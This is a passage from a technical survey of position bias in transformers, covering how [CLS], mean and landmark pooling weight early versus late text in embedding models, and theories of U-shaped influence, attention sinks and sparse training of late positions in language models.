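In German, mGTE's embedding of a three-article document is close to an embedding of the first article. This is the clearest demonstration that a text loses weight purely because of its position.

The loss does not grow steadily with position, though. In German documents of six articles, mGTE's similarities from first to last were 0.66, 0.44, 0.48, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.56. The second article had the lowest similarity, so checking only the last article would show a moderate loss and miss the larger one near the front.

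The drop from the first article to the second was 0.51 in German and 0.05 in English. A position encoding is applied the same way in both languages, so something the model learned must account for most of that difference. In documents that mixed languages, English articles kept much of their weight even when they came late.

Schuhmacher and colleagues admit that similarity to a separately embedded article is a proxy for how much of the article the document vector contains. Joined encyclopedia articles also aren't typical documents. The design best suits newspaper pages, the case they had in mind. Anyone with a [CLS] encoder can repeat the test by joining a few of their own texts in every order and checking whether the first text is always the most similar to the document vector.

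### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four causes: the position encoding, the contrastive training that turns a language model or encoder into an embedding model, writers' habit of putting the main point first, and truncation, which removes the ends of long training texts. These causes can act together. For example, contrastive training teaches a model to place matching texts close together and other texts far apart, so if writers usually put the matching part at the front of a document, the model learns to favor the front.

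Lee and colleagues favour truncation as the explanation. They reason that positions that are often cut off get fewer training updates, which a later section discusses. When they shuffled the sentences of their test documents, earlier sentences still had more influence on the embedding. The correlations between a sentence's position and its weight were small, from −0.08 for the ALiBi models to −0.13 for those with absolute positions, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling rules out the structure of the test documents as the cause, but not that of the training documents, where the main point may often have come first. The result therefore fits truncation and this writing habit equally well.

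Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, separated the stages of training. They gave T5-base, a 220-million-parameter encoder-decoder, RoPE positions and a window of 2,048 tokens, and tested it after each of three stages:

- After language-model pretraining on 8 billion tokens of web documents, the model filled in missing words equally well in all parts of the input. Its embeddings showed no noticeable preference for the beginning either.
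- After contrastive pretraining, in which two random crops from one document count as a match, the document vector was most similar to the document's first tenth, and the similarity tended to fall from there.
- Fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with relevant documents, made the preference stronger. When Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage to the front of its document, retrieval improved, and when they moved it anywhere else, it got worse.

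RoPE and the same window were present from the first stage, so neither was enough to cause the bias. The crops were taken at random places, which covers the middle of a document more often than its edges, so the sampling would have favoured the middle, if anything. Coelho and colleagues suspect the bias comes from how web pages are written, with the early paragraphs representing the page best. In the MS MARCO training documents, the relevant passage starts a median of 746 characters from the beginning.

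The model in the experiment reads out through a separate decoder that produces one token, so it has no [CLS] at position 0 that is far from the tail. The experiment shows that the bias can arise without that distance, but not how much the distance adds in encoders that read from the first token.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, closed most of that gap by changing the data. They had a language model write queries that only one third of a Wikipedia article could answer, and kept a query only if three rerankers agreed on which third. They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models four times each, on about 41,000 examples, with the evidence always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or split evenly among the three positions. Document lengths were the same in all four sets. The models included BERT-base and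 two sizes of ModernBERT, which read from [CLS], and four language models, which read from the last token.

All eight came to prefer the position they had trained on. ModernBERT-large, tested on the FineWeb-Edu questions, gave these NDCG@10 scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Fine-tuned on evidence at | Answer in first third | Answer in last third |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| The end | 0.475 | 0.743 |

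A [CLS] encoder with RoPE can thus prefer the end of a text after fine-tuning on a modest number of examples. Truncation can't explain the reversal, because it was the same in both cases. Training on evenly divided evidence nearly removed the preference. Yu and colleagues measure position sensitivity as one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best score across positions. For ModernBERT-large, it was 0.426 after training on beginnings and 0.116 after training on evenly divided evidence. Average scores didn't drop.

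Before fine-tuning, the encoders leaned mildly towards the start and the language models towards the end, as expected if tokens near the reading position have an advantage. Architecture and pretraining therefore contribute a starting tendency, which fine-tuning data can override. The main reservation is that the longest documents had only 8,192 characters, or very roughly 2,000 tokens, where RoPE's position factor with base 10,000 is still above 0.1. Nobody has run the same experiment on documents of 8,000 tokens, where the position factor no longer supports a plain match.

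These results also explain why the bias lasts so long in practice. On three standard retrieval sets, two of which have most of their evidence near the beginning, the begin-trained models averaged 0.393 and the evenly trained ones 0.345. A developer who picks the model with the best benchmark score may well pick the more biased one.

Evidence on finished models is consistent with this up to a point. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten embedding models on questions with known answer positions, grouping documents by length to separate its effect from that of position. Average position sensitivity rose from 0.18 for documents up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those between 1,536 and 2,048. The two [CLS] models reached 0.62 and 0.44. But the most sensitive model, NV-Embed-v2 at 0.81, uses a variant of mean pooling and prefers the *end* of documents. Zeng and colleagues found no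 clear link between sensitivity and pooling or type of attention. Testing ten models that differ in many ways at once can't settle whether either matters. For example, the two [CLS] models also produce some of the shortest vectors in the group.

Attention from [CLS] still matters. Training data can shape where [CLS] attends, and that attention then shapes the embedding. Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the second link in mGTE without retraining it. In the upper half of its layers, they forced [CLS] to give each block of 128 tokens the same total attention, keeping the relative weights within each block. The first article's similarity to the document fell, and the later articles' similarity rose. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested a gentler correction on the PosIR questions. In two first-token models, position sensitivity fell at every document length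 tested, and retrieval scores mostly held or improved. These results suggest that the early bias is not only in the token vectors. If it were, equalising attention from [CLS] would have done little.

### Mean pooling

Mean pooling looks like the obvious fix because it weights all tokens equally, which gives the tail 12.5% of the average in the running example. Doshi and colleagues call it position-independent.

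These measurements don't show that mean pooling removes the early bias. In the English results in the table of joined articles above, mean-pooled jina-v3 lost more than mGTE after the first article. Coelho and colleagues found the same early preference with average pooling as with their decoder. When Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base with [CLS], mean, maximum and last-token pooling, each version favored the positions where the evidence appeared in its training set. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* reports that averaging the tokens of a CLIP text encoder adapted to long captions didn't reduce its early bias and generally made retrieval slightly worse.

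Weighting the final vectors equally doesn't help if they already contain information from the beginning of the document. Schuhmacher and colleagues checked this in jina-v3 by averaging only the final vectors of one article inside the joined document and comparing the result with the article embedded alone. The first article kept most of its meaning, but later articles differed more from their standalone embeddings, which means that earlier layers had mixed other content into their tokens. The tail's 12.5% of the average therefore partly represented other content.

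An encoder can therefore give the end of the input a fair share of weight at the reading step and still underuse it. Moving text around in the input can reveal this.

### Landmark pooling

Doshi and colleagues at IBM propose a method between [CLS] pooling and mean pooling. Like mean pooling, it draws information from across the document, but it keeps a few special tokens that, like [CLS], can learn what to attend to.

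The software first tokenises the text without special tokens and cuts it into chunks of a fixed size, say 128 tokens. It puts [CLS] in front and adds the existing separator token [SEP] after every chunk as a landmark. The encoder processes the whole sequence normally, and every landmark can attend to the entire document in layers that allow it. The embedding is the average of the landmarks' final vectors, excluding those of ordinary tokens, [CLS] and padding. During training, the chunk size varies at random between 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens so that one model works with any of these sizes later.

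In the running example, chunks of 128 give about 32 landmarks, four of them in the tail, in proportion to its length. No token is then more than 128 positions from a landmark. RoPE's decay still operates, but it now favours the tokens near each landmark, including those in the tail. In attention plots on long documents, the landmark version of mmBERT showed no early concentration, even after fine-tuning on only 512 tokens. The landmarks also kept a good deal of local information. In documents with about 250 chunks, matching landmarks with the chunks around them succeeded within ten guesses at least 58% of the time. Landmarks matched the chunk before them better than the chunk after.

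The table shows retrieval results for ModernBERT-base, fine-tuned on MS MARCO passages of up to 512 tokens and tested on short and long texts. Most scores are NDCG@10, and higher is better.

| Pooling | Short texts, average | Long documents (MLDR) | Code search (COIR) | Very long documents (LongEmbed) | Average of the three long tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 45.2 | 24.9 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
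| Mean | 44.3 | 28.0 | 44.1 | 62.7 | 44.9 |
| Mean of every 64th ordinary token | 41.7 | 15.7 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Landmarks every 32 tokens | 46.1 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 62.4 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks every 256 tokens | 45.2 | 28.7 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 43.5 |

[CLS] fell furthest behind mean pooling on the longest documents, where it scored almost 20 points lower. Landmarks did as well as [CLS] on short texts and better on long ones. Reading from several places isn't enough, because ordinary tokens at regular intervals (third row) did worse than any other method in the table. Inserting extra [CLS] tokens into a model trained with only one also failed here, averaging 28.1 on the long tests, although it helped a different encoder.

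These scores are averages over whole benchmarks and aren't broken down by the answer's position, so a gain on long documents may come from answers in the middle as much as from answers near the end.

Training on longer texts narrows the gap, but only on documents like those in the training mix. Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT-base at maximum lengths from 512 to 8,192 tokens, on a mix that included documents like those in MLDR. On MLDR, the [CLS] version rose from 31.7 to 49.1, nearly matching the landmark version's 49.6. On LongEmbed, which was not in the training mix, it rose from 46.1 to 56.2, still well below the landmark version's 71.3. Better training data can correct much of the [CLS] bias, as Yu and colleagues' results would suggest, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of long document.

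Mean pooling scores highest in some of these comparisons. After training on full MS MARCO documents, the encoder gte-en-mlm-base averaged 41.4 on the long tests with mean pooling, 40.7 with landmarks and 36.1 with [CLS]. ModernBERT-base, trained the same way, averaged 45.3 with both mean pooling and landmarks, and 44.1 with [CLS]. One task, finding a document by a single passkey buried in it, raised the [CLS] average considerably. On that task [CLS] scored 82.8, mean pooling 75.8 and landmarks only 58.5, which suggests that averaging over many landmarks can dilute an isolated fact. Mean pooling came last on MLDR, where mmBERT-base, fine-tuned on short multilingual texts, scored 17.0 with mean pooling, 24.9 with [CLS] and 38.7 with landmarks.

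## Language models that read from the last token

A language model given a 4,096-token input produces its output from token 4,096, which is in the tail. The trained models that researchers have measured usually give the start and end of the input more than their share of influence and the middle the least, so a plot of influence against position is roughly U-shaped. Accuracy often follows the same curve. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts the experiment that gave the pattern its usual name, "lost in the middle". In that experiment, models such as GPT-3.5 answered questions worst when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt.

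The causal mask shifts influence towards the first token, and the shift grows with every layer. Residual connections and distance-based position encodings keep influence near the end of the input, and layer normalisation may do so too. How much influence the last tokens have depends on the balance between these effects.

### Even attention over four tokens

Suppose every token in "The dam burst overnight" spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. "The" attends only to itself, "dam" gives 1/2 to each of two tokens, "burst" gives 1/3 to each of three, and "overnight" gives 1/4 to each of four, so after one layer it draws equally on all of them.

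In the second layer it again gives 1/4 to each position, but the positions now hold blends. Position 1 still holds only "The", while "The" makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its total share is

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52$$

Position 1 can't attend to "dam", so the share for "dam" is ¼(½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27. "Burst" gets 0.15 and "overnight" only 0.06. "The" gained share because every later token already included information from it, even though no attention weight was larger for "The" than for the other tokens.

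The second row of the table shows the case with a residual connection, where half of each layer's output is the unchanged incoming vector. The table also shows what happens with more layers or a smaller share for attention.

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Shares added over layers | The | dam | burst | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
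| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The second and fourth rows have the U shape. The third row also has a residual connection, but with eight layers it is more lopsided than the first. The shape depends on how much mixing the layers do in total.

### When influence collapses onto the first token

The convergence proof by Wu and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the general version of the first row, with no residual connections. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, as do the accumulated value matrices. The share of the token at position $j$ after $t$ layers is then at most

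$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks faster for larger $j$, so it squeezes the latest tokens hardest.

The proof depends on the softmax never giving a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Every later token therefore gives some weight to the first, directly or through other tokens, while the first can attend only to itself. Restricting attention to a sliding window slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a shared prefix of several tokens, the influence ends up spread over that prefix.

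Trained models don't collapse like this, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues address it by putting the residual connection back. They use rollout, but replace its fixed half-and-half mix with a share $\lambda_t$ for each layer:

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lVert x+u\rVert + \lVert u\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+u\rVert}$$

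Here $A_t$ holds the layer's attention weights (adjusted for value vectors in RoPE models), $x$ is the incoming signal and $u$ is what attention adds to it. If $x$ has length 10 and $u$ has length 2 at a right angle to $x$, the sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.11. If $u$ points the same way as $x$, $\lambda$ is 0.17. So a layer whose attention output is small compared with the incoming signal does little mixing, whatever its attention weights are.

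They then prove three things about a network of finite depth. Adding a layer under a causal mask never moves influence away from the start. Lowering the $\lambda$ values or using a position encoding that favours recent tokens moves influence towards the end. These results assume that later tokens attend, on average, at least as far towards the end as earlier tokens do. In the RoPE models tested, only 0.42% of comparisons violated this assumption, and by tiny amounts.

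These forces don't guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct three-token attention weights that meet the assumption but give the middle token 84% of the influence.

In a network of unlimited depth, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the $\lambda$ values is finite. If the sum grows without limit, everything collapses onto the first token, so a constant share of 0.5, or even 0.01, eventually causes collapse. This extends the proof by Wu and colleagues, which covers the case where every $\lambda$ is 1. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so its sum is always finite and the theorem can't be used to classify it. The sum is still the number to look at, and the third column of the table above lists it as total mixing.

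### Testing the theory on trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predicted profiles with measured ones in ten language models, from 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings. They measured influence with gradients, as described earlier, and scored the mismatch as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, divided by the input length. The table gives average distances. The averages for 2,048 tokens come from their results for the ten models on Wikipedia.

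| Comparison | Attention only | Half-and-half mix | Measured mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, gradients, 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 256 tokens, removing tokens, 10 models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 tokens, gradients, 10 models | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

On a 256-token input, 0.62 means influence is misplaced by about 158 positions on average, and 0.09 means about 23. The half-and-half mix fails mainly in deep models. At 2,048 tokens, it did almost as well as the measured mix on the three ALiBi models with about 7 billion parameters (0.15 to 0.20 against 0.14 to 0.16), but was far off on the larger ones.

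The ALiBi predictions are more impressive than the RoPE ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues set all the content scores to zero, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalty in the attention weights, and their predictions still came within 0.02 to 0.19 of the measured profiles at 256 tokens. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which works by rotating the content vectors. The RoPE predictions instead use each model's own attention, averaged over many texts, so they partly describe what the model learned.

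In a harder test, they multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would shift. The predicted direction was right in all 24 cases, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, they predicted that stronger attention would move 1.41 percentage points of influence to the first 26 tokens, but it moved 0.78.

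None of this shows that the U-shaped pattern in influence causes the one in accuracy, a question Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open. An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that training data also matters. They trained small attention networks to look up a label in a list of eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks preferred earlier items, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training answers were always first or last in the list. Language models may have learned part of their preference for both ends from their training data, as the encoders in the previous section learned theirs from the position of the evidence.

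### The profile before training

Chowdhury asks how much of the U exists before a model has seen any text. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to even and the four-token example becomes exact. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the input, $H$ the number of layers and $\alpha$ the constant share of attention in each. For a long input, the influence on the last token has the density

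$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) \;+\; \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term is a spike on the last token alone. It represents the route that goes through every residual connection and no attention. In the sum, $r$ counts the layers in which the information moved by attention. An even profile would have a density of 1 everywhere.

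The sum falls steadily from the start of the input to the end. An untrained model therefore gives the least influence to the tokens just before the last one, and these make up most of the tail. If $H$ is 24 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the last token accounts for 8.0% of the influence, and the other 511 tokens of the tail share 2.9%. The tail as a whole gets about 11%, close to its even share of 12.5%, but a sentence in the middle of the tail gets less than a quarter of its even share.

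Chowdhury checked the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, and the distance between them was 0.02. Removing RoPE barely changed the profile, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the versions with and without it.

The pretrained version of the same model, averaged over 200 sequences, also favours both ends of the input, but at the end it favours the last 10% to 15% of the tokens (roughly 200 to 300) instead of only the last one. This suggests that training produces most of the tail's advantage. The pretrained model also has sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents, which the untrained model lacks.

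Chowdhury is more pessimistic about the middle of the input, concluding that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture. His evidence is that the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after. This result comes from one small model, and the ratio also rises when training makes the peaks taller, so it is weak evidence of how well the model can use the middle when a task requires it.

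He and Herasimchyk et al. also criticise each other's work. He calls their claim about architecture partly circular, because they measure the mixing shares in trained models. They point out that his formula gives a falling curve with one isolated point at the end, whereas trained models show a broad U. Both objections seem right, since his theory explains the profile a model starts with and theirs describes the profile after training.

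### Layer normalisation

In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that stacked causal attention should favour early tokens, yet decoders without position encoding tend to attend to nearby ones. They attribute the difference to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length before attention.

The four tokens show how this could work. After one layer of even attention, position $j$ holds the average of the first $j$ token vectors. If the token vectors are unrelated and equally long, position 4 has the same dot product with every position, because positions that share more tokens with it also have shorter vectors, and the two effects cancel exactly. Normalisation removes the differences in length, so the similarity to position 4 depends only on the overlap. It becomes $\sqrt{j/4}$, which is 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 for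 positions 1, 2 and 3. The second layer then gives higher scores to more recent tokens.

Kim and colleagues prove this for second-layer scores in a network that has no learned weights or feed-forward layers and in which each token attends mostly to itself. They also simulate the network with ten tokens and measure recency probability, the chance that the nearer of two earlier tokens gets the higher score. A value of 0.5 means no preference. The table gives the second layer's values for vectors of 16 and 64 numbers.

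| Simulated network | 16 numbers | 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.5005 | 0.5000 |
| Normalisation, unrelated token vectors | 0.5015 | 0.5000 |
| Normalisation, token vectors with a shared component | 0.6382 | 0.5544 |
| The same, with residual connections | 0.5931 | 0.5457 |

The effect is very small unless the token vectors have something in common, as they do in trained models. In a model with several heads, the relevant size is the dimension of one head's vectors (64 in the original transformer), so the right-hand column is probably closer to real models. A recency probability of 0.55 is a weak preference.

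Chowdhury leaves normalisation out because it rescales all tokens alike at initialisation. That holds for the input to the first layer, but an attention layer shrinks later vectors more than earlier ones, so normalisation then rescales them by different amounts. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave it out, because their predictions fit without it. Kim and colleagues didn't test how the effect interacts with RoPE or whether it survives training, so it is at most a small addition to the other forces.

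### How much position encoding matters

This is where the theories disagree most. For an ALiBi-style penalty with slope $m$, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token $x$ positions back after $t$ layers is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes from the token to the reading position and grows with distance. The second is the penalty. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With 32 layers, the peak is 49 tokens back for the steepest of ALiBi's usual slopes (1/2) and 240 tokens back for a slope of 1/8. For the gentlest slope, 1/256, it is about 8,200 tokens back, so in a 4,096-token input the first token would have the most influence. Real ALiBi models combine heads with different slopes and have residual connections, which shift the influence towards the end.

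RoPE has a much weaker effect in their analysis, which covers only the slowest pair of coordinates. That pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and the weight of a token $x$ positions back falls roughly as $e^{-c(x/10{,}000)^2}$ for some constant $c$. With $c = 1$, a token 1,000 positions back keeps 99% of its weight, compared with 2% under ALiBi's gentlest head, and one 4,000 positions back keeps 85%. The weight falls faster in a head that also uses the faster coordinate pairs, as in the calculation for encoders. In the label-lookup experiments, the ALiBi-style penalty shifted the preference towards recent items considerably more than RoPE did.

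Chowdhury argues that RoPE has no effect at initialisation. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution, so the expected attention stays even. He concludes that flattening RoPE's decay only treats a symptom, though he says such changes aren't useless.

The argument holds for random weights, but it relies on a symmetry that training removes by giving queries and keys particular directions. Trained models do depend on their position encoding. In the length experiments described earlier, stretching RoPE's rotations and slightly sharpening the scores restored retrieval on longer inputs without retraining. These experiments are more relevant than the result at initialisation when deciding whether position encoding is to blame in a trained model.

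### Over-squashing

*Transformers Need Glasses!* (2024) makes the best argument that late tokens are at a disadvantage in language models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) summarise and extend it in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* A causal model's output is more sensitive to early tokens because there are more routes from them to the last position. For some inputs, the model also loses the information at the very end. If the last two tokens are the same and the text before them grows, the final vectors at those two positions can become almost identical.

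Suppose a single attention layer weights all $n$ input tokens equally, so the output at the last position is their average. If two inputs differ only in their last token, their outputs at that position differ by $1/n$ of the difference between those tokens. That is 10% for 10 tokens and 0.02% for 4,096.

The residual connection protects the last token because the token's own vector passes straight through each layer. How much it protects the token depends on the mixing share. After 32 layers with a share of 0.1, about 3.4% of the last position's vector still comes from its own token along this direct route. With a share of 0.5, that fraction is about two parts in ten billion.

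Barbero and colleagues extend the first part to models with several heads. They prove that a token's effect on a later position is at most a constant times the sum, over all routes between the two, of the product of the attention weights along each route. Since this is only an upper limit, a token with many routes can have a large influence but doesn't have to. The measured profiles of trained models also have a peak at the end that the number of routes alone would not predict.

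The result therefore shows that language models can fail when the end of a long input differs only slightly from a long run of similar material before it. This could happen with the last row of a long table of near-identical numbers, or with the exact count of a repeated item. A direct check is to change only the last item and see whether the output changes. The result doesn't show that language models generally neglect the tail.

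### Attention sinks

The same work offers an explanation for attention sinks. If every layer mixed information freely, the vectors at different positions would grow more alike, which Barbero and colleagues call over-mixing. A head can avoid adding to it by attending to a token with a short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the existing vectors. For example, they found a head in Gemma 7B that reacts strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which had the shortest value vector in their example.

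They tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer inputs. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters at different input lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training length increased to 2,048.

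A head that gives the first token 80% of its attention may therefore be inactive on that input. An inactive head has a small output, so it lowers the mixing share $\lambda$, in Herasimchyk and colleagues' terms, and helps later tokens keep their influence. This is another reason to use the corrected tail ratio from the section on measurement.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a different source, a constant that the model adds to every query. The first layer turns the position vector of token 1 into a few very large numbers, and the key matrices line these up with that constant. On 300 inputs of 40 tokens, later tokens gave the first token 56% of their attention. Setting the constant to zero cut this to 25%, and replacing the first position vector with the second cut it to 2%. Zeroing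 the first token's own vector left the share at 56%, so the sink depends on the position rather than the word. Many models with sinks have no such constant or no position vectors, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise in different ways in different architectures. A fix for one architecture may therefore not work for another.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, suggest that attention sinks have a cause that is present before training. At initialisation, the attention output at position $i$ averages $i$ unrelated vectors, so its variance is $1/i$ of the original. Only the first token keeps its full variance, which makes it stand out and may be why it becomes a sink during training. They trained a 12-layer Llama-style model with the attention output at each position multiplied by $\sqrt{i/T}$, where $T$ is the maximum length, to even out the variance.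 This nearly eliminated sinks. The model's perplexity was 21.02 on one test set and 30.48 on another, compared with 21.33 and 30.36 for the ordinary model.

This seems to contradict the idea that models need sinks to avoid over-mixing. But the correction may itself reduce mixing somewhat, because multiplying by $\sqrt{i/T}$ shrinks the attention output at every position before the last. However, multiplying by $\sqrt{i}$, which enlarges the outputs, also reduced sinks, though less completely, and perplexity stayed close to the ordinary model's. Over-mixing should matter most in deep models with long inputs, so a 12-layer model with a 2,048-token window may not need much protection from it.

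The sink does matter when running an existing model. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the start token always in first place. When they left that token out at test time, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. It helps to check that the software adds the start token the model was trained with before concluding that the model neglects part of its input.

### Inputs near the context limit

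The tests of the rollout theories stop at 2,048 tokens, but many current models accept far more. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) reports that position effects change as the input fills the context window. Position effects measured on short prompts may therefore differ in prompts that nearly fill the window, even in the same model.

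The test should use inputs as long as those the model will handle in practice, with the deciding sentence placed in turn near the start, in the middle and in the tail. It should also record the sentence's distance from the last token, because instructions or filler text after the sentence can push it out of the favoured region. In Chowdhury's pretrained model, that region covered only the last 200 to 300 of 2,048 tokens. If it were equally narrow in a 4,096-token input, a sentence at the front of the 512-token tail would lie outside it.

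## How rarely late positions are trained

In every transformer with softmax attention, training corrects an attention score in proportion to the weight the score already produces, so a sentence that gets little attention also gets little correction. How much this hurts the end of an input depends on whether the model has parameters used only for late positions, as BERT does, or uses the same parameters at every position, as RoPE models do.

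### The gradient to an attention score

Take one head and one attending token. The head gives token $j$ the weight $a_j$ and adds up the value vectors into an output $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Let $u$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $o$, the direction in which moving the output raises the loss fastest. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradient to the scores as follows:

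1. A little more weight on token $j$ moves the output along $v_j$, which changes the loss at the rate $u \cdot v_j$.
2. Raising the score $s_j$ raises $a_j$ at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$. Because the weights sum to 1, it also lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_j a_k$.
3. Multiplying these rates and adding over all tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\, u \cdot (v_j - o)$$

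The last factor compares the token's value with the attended average. Gradient descent raises the token's score if its value would lower the loss more than the average does, and lowers the score otherwise. The factor $a_j$ scales this change. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same formula with the sums restricted to the tokens that the mask allows, so a masked token gets no gradient.

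In the running example, the deciding sentence gets 42% of the attention at 4,096 tokens and 8% at 32,768. Other things equal, its scores get about a fifth of the correction in the longer input. But the average $o$ also changes, because it contains less of the sentence. If the sentence's tokens all share one value vector and the remaining tokens share another, the gradient to the sentence's advantage is proportional to $A(1-A)$, where $A$ is the sentence's total weight. This is 0.24 in the short input and 0.08 in the long one, a threefold drop. It is only 0.06 for a sentence with 94% of the attention, so a small gradient doesn't by itself mean that the sentence is neglected.

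Larger errors can make up for the lost attention weight. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's output score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. If losing attention cuts $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the gradient becomes nine times larger in size, which more than offsets the threefold drop in weight. But its size can never exceed 1, while the attention weight can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a sentence with 0.1% of the attention gets almost no correction however wrong the answer is.

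Value vectors also receive smaller gradients when their tokens get little attention. The gradient to $v_j$ is the sum of the error signals from all the tokens that attend to token $j$, each multiplied by the attention weight that token gives to $j$. Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop, in which a useful token gains weight, receives more of the error signal and becomes more useful. Their derivation covers a single head in a single layer. In a full transformer, the gradients update query, key and value matrices that all positions share, so a late token also benefits from updates produced by other tokens.

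### Learned absolute positions

BERT has a separate vector for each position, so the vector for position 511 learns only from training texts long enough to put a real token there. In shorter texts, padding fills that position, the attention mask hides it, and the vector gets no update.

Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, counted the updates while fine-tuning BERT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions in which the model has to mark the answer in a passage. Training updated position 0 in every step and position 511 in only 62.58% of them. If each step processed several texts, the real gap was larger, since one long text is enough for a step to count. They then grouped the results by where the predicted answer started:

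| Start of the predicted answer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Positions 0 to 127 | 65.36 |
| Positions 128 to 255 | 58.45 |
| Positions 256 to 383 | 57.42 |
| Positions 384 to 511 | 57.03 |

Tao and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't strictly fair. The groups contain different questions, and the model's predictions determine which group a question falls into. Nearly all of the drop also comes between the first two rows, which is hard to attribute to too little training because the vectors involved were updated in more than 60% of steps.

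Their remedy, Random Padding, is a better test because it changes the updates without changing the questions. During fine-tuning, it moves a random number of padding tokens from the end of the input to the gap between [CLS] and the question. Suppose a text has 300 real tokens in a window of 512. If 150 of the 212 padding tokens move, [CLS] stays at position 0 and the other 299 real tokens occupy positions 151 to 449. The question and passage stay together, so the distances between their tokens don't change. At test time, the padding is all at the end.

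They trained BERT and two later encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, on shortened passages and tested them on passages of 100 to 800 words. All three models use the same kind of position table. The results table shows how many F1 points Random Padding added on the test set.

| Length of training passages | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 words | +1.07 | +1.45 | +1.37 |
| About 250 words | +1.06 | +0.80 | +0.46 |
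| About 400 words | +0.42 | −0.13 | +0.44 |

The gains shrink as the training passages get longer, as expected if missing updates are the problem. For BERT trained on 100-word passages, the gains also occur where that explanation predicts, on questions with no answer in the first 100 tokens. F1 on those questions rose from 39.67 to 43.43, while F1 on the rest fell slightly, from 71.92 to 71.14.

Training on 400-word passages without Random Padding raised that last group's score to 51.51, a gain about three times as large. Most of the benefit of longer training texts must therefore come from something other than better position vectors.

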